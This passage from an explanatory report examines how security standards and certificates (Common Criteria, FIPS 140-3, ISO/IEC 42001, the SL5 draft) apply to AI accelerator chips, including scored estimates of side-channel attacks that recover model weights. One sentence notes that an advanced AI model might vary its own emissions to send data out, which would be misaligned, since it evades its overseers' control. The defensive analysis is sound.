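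Factories also have to protect their photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. (These are unrelated to masking as a defence against side channels.) Locked storage, entry records and controlled disposal are ordinary physical security, and an auditor can check them on site.

Provisioning keys are even more valuable. These are secrets a factory loads into chips to give them identities or let them decrypt their software. If the camera maker gives each of its 50,000 cameras a separate key and an attacker needs a week to extract one, extracting them all would take about 960 years. But a thief who copies the factory's key database gets them all at once. ISO/IEC 27002 recommends physical protection for the equipment that creates and stores keys, records of key use, and a procedure for replacing stolen keys.

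Access controls also protect the design against changes. The source-code control is partly meant to prevent anyone from adding unauthorised functions, and the same precautions can make it harder for an insider to add a hardware Trojan.

These protections depend on every company in the supply chain. The company that designs a chip often pays others to manufacture it, package it and mount it on a board, and each may handle files or keys. A certificate for the design office covers how that office chooses and monitors its suppliers, but doesn't certify the suppliers. An attacker can look for the company with the weakest security, so a buyer needs to know who loads the keys and whether that company's own certificate covers the work.

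### What standards for AI add

Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) wrote *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. They concluded that general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 can "partially mitigate" the risks to AI systems. They reasoned that AI is essentially software, so measures that protect other software should also protect AI if organisations get guidance on how to apply them.

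That reasoning works better for a model on a company's server than for one in a camera, where the attacker can measure the chip. Bezombes and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems can include hardware and infrastructure, which need their own guidance. Their examples of threats to confidentiality are carefully chosen queries to a model and leaks caused by human error or a careless supplier. For attacks on hardware, they refer readers to reports from ETSI, a European standards organisation.

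They also point out that ISO/IEC 27001 compliance applies to an organisation and not to a system, while the right protection depends on the system. They found no standards that adequately described the skills needed to audit, test and certify the security of AI systems. The camera maker's auditor may therefore be unfamiliar with electromagnetic analysis, and so unlikely to ask about it.

ISO/IEC 42001, which was still a draft when ENISA's report appeared, was published in December 2023. It sets requirements for managing AI responsibly across an organisation, and companies can be certified against it much as they can against ISO/IEC 27001. One of its controls is to document the computing resources an organisation's AI systems use. A company that does this properly will know which chips run its models, which is a sensible start for a risk assessment. But as with ISO/IEC 27001, the certificate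 covers a management system, so it is not evidence that those chips resist attack.

Other documents deal more directly with AI security. Bezombes and colleagues list ISO/IEC 27090, then at an early stage, which is meant to help organisations understand, detect and reduce security threats to AI systems. ETSI had already published *The Role of Hardware in Security of AI* and was preparing a security framework for AI computing platforms. These ETSI documents come from a group that studies problems before formal standards exist. They can help a company decide which attacks to consider, but it can't present them as proof that its chip passed a test.

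Bezombes and colleagues recommend ISO/IEC 15408, the standard behind Common Criteria, for analyzing a particular system. The camera maker could use it to define the camera's chip as the product under evaluation and to list an attacker who owns the camera as one of the threats.

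## Which standards test the chip itself?

Two families of standards require a laboratory to examine the product itself. Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) can cover anything from a smartcard to an operating system. FIPS 140-3, a US standard based on ISO/IEC 19790, covers cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and encrypt or sign data. In both cases, the laboratory examines only what the manufacturer submits, which may be a small part of the chip.

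### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

An evaluation has four main steps:

1. The manufacturer writes a security target. This document defines the product under evaluation, what it protects, which threats it has to withstand and which functions do the work.
2. An independent laboratory examines the design, the manuals and the manufacturer's own tests. At higher levels, it also checks how the development sites protect the design.
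3. The laboratory carries out a vulnerability analysis. It looks for ways to defeat the product, tries the promising ones and rates their difficulty.
4. A certification body reviews the results and decides whether to issue a certificate.

The certificate gives an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7, which mainly describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. One component of it, AVA_VAN, sets the strength of the attacker the product must resist. That strength is "enhanced-basic" at AVA_VAN.3, "moderate" at AVA_VAN.4 and "high" at AVA_VAN.5, the usual level for smartcard chips.

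A TU Graz lecture (2024) discusses whether a device is still secure after a successful attack. Under Common Criteria, it can be if the attack demands more than the attacker described in the security target could manage. The laboratory measures those demands with a score called attack potential.

Smartcard evaluators have their own tables for scoring attacks, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published in draft as *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). They give an attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of samples and equipment it requires, and more points if it depends on special samples, such as chips with known secrets. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, notes that the smartcard method scores two phases separately, while the general method combines them. Identification is developing the attack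 and demonstrating it once. Exploitation is repeating it on another copy of the product by following the first attacker's instructions. The final score is the sum of the two.

### Scoring BarraCUDA

BarraCUDA recovered 316 first-layer weights from an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano. The points below are an unofficial estimate for illustration, not a laboratory's rating.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation | Reason |
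|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 4 | Over a month to develop (an assumption), under a week to repeat |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | An expert devises the attack, a less skilled person can follow the script |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | Public information and the attackers' own reverse engineering |
| Number of samples | 0 | 0 | Fewer than ten boards |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | Specialised, costing €10,000 to €200,000 |
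| Samples with known secrets | 0 | Not applicable | Anyone can load their own weights onto a second board |
| Total | 13 | 10 | |

Repeating the attack takes about four days, including some 32 hours to analyse the 316 weights.

The total is 23. In ENISA's table, a score of 21 to 24 means the product withstands enhanced-basic attackers, 25 to 30 means moderate and 31 or more means high. The board would therefore satisfy AVA_VAN.3 but fail the two levels above it. The result depends on the laboratory's judgement. If the laboratory decided that developing the attack took separate experts in side channels and reverse engineering, two more points would move the board into the moderate band.

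The score also depends on what the board is supposed to protect. ENISA gives no exploitation points when the first attack reveals a master key shared by all copies of the product, because later attackers have nothing left to do. The same reasoning applies to model weights if they are identical in every camera. Applying the rule to weights would cut the score from 23 to 13, which is too low for any rating.

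The score could also go up if the security target protects the complete network rather than individual weights. The laboratory would then have to judge whether the attack could realistically reach the deeper layers. If it decides the attack could not, the board counts as resistant to high attack potential. The same experiment could therefore lead to the worst rating or the best one, depending on how the manufacturer defines the secret.

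### What the four levels of FIPS 140-3 require

FIPS 140-3 has no comparable score. A laboratory checks the module against a list of requirements, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart validate the result. The requirements apply to everything inside a boundary that the manufacturer defines. *FIPS 140 Certifications*, a page by the module maker Thales TCT, notes that the module may be only part of the product on sale, such as an encryption card inside a server.

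ISO/IEC 19790 has four security levels. For a hardware module, the physical requirements are roughly as follows:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque housing or coating that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong housing or hard coating, erasure of keys when someone opens a cover, and safe behaviour at extreme temperatures and voltages |
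| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction with immediate erasure, and protection against induced faults |

A module can have a higher level for physical security than overall, because its overall level is the lowest of its individual ratings.

Power analysis and radio emissions come under a separate heading, non-invasive security. ISO/IEC 17825 describes how to test for them, using statistical leakage tests similar to TVLA. ISO/IEC 19790 requires such testing only at levels 3 and 4, while levels 1 and 2 require only documentation of any defences. The first edition of ISO/IEC 17825, from 2016, set limits of 10,000 traces at level 3 and 100,000 at level 4. A leakage test usually finds a signal with far fewer traces than an attacker would need to exploit it, but both limits are well below the 300,000 traces that BarraCUDA needed to recover an average 8-bit weight.

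FIPS 140-3 has been even less demanding in practice. NIST's initial guidance included no approved test metrics for non-invasive attacks, so a manufacturer could mark that part of the standard as not applicable. A buyer who cares about side channels should therefore check what the certificate lists under non-invasive security, even for a module at level 3 or 4.

Two other ISO/IEC documents can help a laboratory plan its work, but neither leads to a certificate. TS 30104 surveys physical attacks, from simple to very complex, and gives guidance on designing and testing tamper protection against them. TR 5891 surveys ways to monitor running hardware and use the results to assess its security. It covers processors and systems on a chip but leaves out memory devices, where an accelerator keeps most of its weights.

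### Cheaper schemes for embedded chips

A full Common Criteria evaluation is expensive for a chip that costs a few euros. SESIP, a method for connected devices, simplifies Common Criteria and lets a device maker reuse a certified chip's results. Its five levels range from a self-assessment to testing comparable to that for smartcards. PSA Certified, which Arm and several partners founded, focuses on a chip's root of trust. Its level 1 is a questionnaire, level 2 adds laboratory tests against software attacks, and level 3 adds physical attacks such as fault injection.

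Arm's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2024) scores attacks by the same five factors as Common Criteria: time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment. PSA Certified has since moved towards being run by the same organisation as SESIP, and GlobalPlatform published a new edition of *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025). Either scheme would suit the processor in a smart camera. The manufacturer could use it to show that the chip starts only approved software and protects its keys, but the test may not have covered the neural unit beside the root of trust.

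### Which AI chips have certificates

Nvidia's H100 has a FIPS 140-3 certificate, number 5446, at level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that worked with Nvidia on the validation. The announcement does not describe the module's boundary, so buyers have to look it up in the security policy on NIST's website. Even if the boundary encloses the whole GPU, level 2 requires only that tampering leave visible signs, not that the GPU resist a probe.

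Other entries on the official lists cover smaller parts or software:

- Nvidia's Vera PSC Cryptographic Module was still under review on 6 November 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, part of a project that collects certification data. The name points to a security controller in Vera, the processor that Nvidia pairs with its Rubin GPUs, and not to the GPU itself.
- Nvidia's software for running several virtual machines on a car's computer received a Common Criteria certificate in February 2026. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* gives its level as EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.3. The plus sign stands for a procedure for handling reported flaws, not for stronger resistance to attack.
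- AMD's Versal, NXP's EdgeLock enclave on the i.MX95 and Apple's Secure Key Store were all undergoing FIPS tests on 28 November 2026, according to NIST's *IUT List*. Chips in all three families can include circuits for neural networks, but the NXP and Apple entries name only the block that guards the keys.

That list had no Nvidia entry and none that named a Google TPU, although NIST withheld one of its 226 entries. This is weak evidence that no other validations are coming. NIST's *Modules In Process List*, which covers the next stage, states that participation is voluntary and that a listing does not guarantee validation.

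Buyers of Jetson boards, for example, could easily misread such a certificate. wolfSSL's *NVIDIA Jetson GPU boards getting FIPS 140-3 OE certification* announces work on validating the company's cryptographic software on the Jetson Orin. Validated encryption software would not have stopped BarraCUDA or Kraken on these boards, because neither attack targeted encryption.

### Why a certified key store leaves the weights exposed

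Suppose a camera maker encrypts its model with a key that never leaves a certified enclave. At start-up, the enclave decrypts the model and passes the decrypted weights to the neural unit. The certificate covers only the enclave, so an attacker can use power analysis on the neural unit to recover the weights without the key.

Drawing a larger module boundary would not be enough to protect model weights under FIPS 140-3. The standard protects keys, passwords and other values on which the cryptography depends. Weights are data that the module has decrypted for its user, and the standard sets no limit on how much information about them a multiplier may leak.

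Common Criteria is more flexible because the manufacturer chooses what to protect. The security target could treat the camera's owner as the attacker, list the weights among the things to protect, and include the multipliers and memory. The laboratory would then have to try attacks like BarraCUDA.

### What the SL5 draft asks of the chip and the building

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for protecting more than these certificates cover. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, so it adds guidance and specific values to existing controls. Version 0.1 came out in March 2026, and Thiergart and colleagues updated it on 4 June without changing the version number. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips, because the task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

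For accelerators that handle the most sensitive weights, the draft divides the work as follows:

| Threat | Left to the facility | Left to the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reaches the hardware | Double-door entrances, alarms and at least two cleared people present | Tamper protection for the compute cores and memory |
| Emissions and power use | Shielded rooms and racks, filtered power | No specific requirement |
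| A compromised host computer | Restrictions on which software may run | Memory isolation that the accelerator controls and the host cannot override |
| Tapped cables | Protected conduits for traffic leaving the secure area | Encryption of the links between accelerators |

The tamper requirement applies wherever confidential data is unencrypted, "not just the root-of-trust components", so it would cover the parts of the chip that a key store's certification does not. The draft also calls for chip companies to prevent tampering during design and manufacture, because a hardware Trojan could bypass every other protection.

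Racks have to weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels. The factor by which this reduces the strength of the field is

10^(100/20) = 100,000

Kraken's far-field signal, at 2,565 MHz, lies within that range. If noise in the receiver dominates, an attacker needs 10 billion times as many traces when the signal is 100,000 times weaker. The 2 million traces that the researchers collected for each weight would become 2 × 10¹⁶, which would take over 600 years to collect at a million traces a second. Shielding on this scale should defeat an antenna outside the rack, but it does not stop a probe inside it. Another reason for the shielding, according to the draft, is that an advanced AI model might vary its own emissions to send messages out.

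Current products fall short of these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the host processor, not on the accelerator itself. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Thiergart and colleagues found no protection against composition attacks, in which a compromised host combines several permitted operations to extract data. They point to a research design called Ascend-CC, which does not trust the host processor and has firmware check the order of operations. They say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

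The draft is much less precise about how to test a chip than about how to shield a rack. It lets each organisation choose tamper mechanisms based on its own risk assessment. It sets neither an attack-potential score nor a FIPS level for accelerators, though it requires at least FIPS 140-3 level 3 for devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. It says buyers should test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, but an accelerator could pass the three checks it names and still leak its weights to a probe. Those checks are that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

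A related problem is that a company's own chief security officer or site manager may certify its facilities. The draft raises the question of whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from July, analyses threats and security gaps across whole data centres and makes basic recommendations. Vulnerable AI accelerators are among the threats it identifies, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. However, the draft is not a test that a chip can pass or fail.

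### Why accelerators are hard to evaluate

ENISA expects testing a new smartcard chip at the highest level to take about three person-months. A data-centre GPU is far larger, and Kraken showed that the weights an attacker can recover depend on the probe's position. Measuring the H100's 814 mm² die once per square millimetre would take 814 positions. The BoMaNet tests recorded 2 million traces a week. At that rate, recording 100,000 traces at each position would take about 285 days and cover only one model. A GPU might produce traces faster, but it also runs many kinds of calculation that could leak in different ways.

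Reusing earlier results could save some of this time. ENISA uses the term "composite evaluation" for testing new software on a chip that is already certified, which takes a laboratory one to three months. A similar approach might help with a family of accelerators that kept the same multiplier design for several generations. But a new manufacturing process or layout can change the leakage even if the logic stays the same.

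Products also change faster than certificates arrive. The H100 was on NIST's list of modules under test from 22 February 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*. Its certificate number falls between those of two certificates dated 28 July and 5 August 2026 in *Cryptographic Testing*, a list published by the laboratory atsec. If NIST issues the numbers in order, validation took about 29 months. By then, Nvidia had introduced Blackwell and Rubin. A deeper test of the multipliers would presumably have taken longer.

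Keeping a chip's design secret makes outside checks difficult, although a manufacturer can show the design to a laboratory in confidence. Secrecy also raises the chip's score. Thiebeauld (2015) gives an example in which an attacker extracts an AES key from a secure chip by power analysis. The attack scores 26 points, or moderate, and 6 of those points are for closely guarded design information. If that information leaked, the score would fall to 20, or basic, without any change to the chip. Nvidia publishes little about its GPUs' security design, and that secrecy could earn such points, but they would mean less as reverse engineering gets cheaper.

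The scoring tables don't fit expensive chips well either. An attack that uses up 29 samples earns 3 points for access. At an assumed €30,000 each, 29 GPUs would cost €870,000, yet a single instrument costing over €200,000 earns up to 11 points. ENISA tells laboratories to consider the cost of samples, but the table counts only their number. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from SOG-IS, a group of European certification agencies, might better suit a GPU in a tamper-responding enclosure. Its annexes cover products such as bank security modules, tachographs and smart meters. ENISA published an edition for the EU's scheme under the same title in 2025.

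The hardest problem is defining a successful attack on weights. Success is easy to judge for a key, because an attacker either has it or can calculate how long guessing the missing bits would take. But a copied model can be as accurate as the original even if some of its weights are slightly wrong, so a chip could meet a requirement to prevent exact recovery and still leak a working model. A better requirement would limit how accurate the attacker's copy may be after a set number of traces and a set amount of retraining. The laboratory would then have to build and test copies for each type of model, which is not part of a smartcard evaluation.
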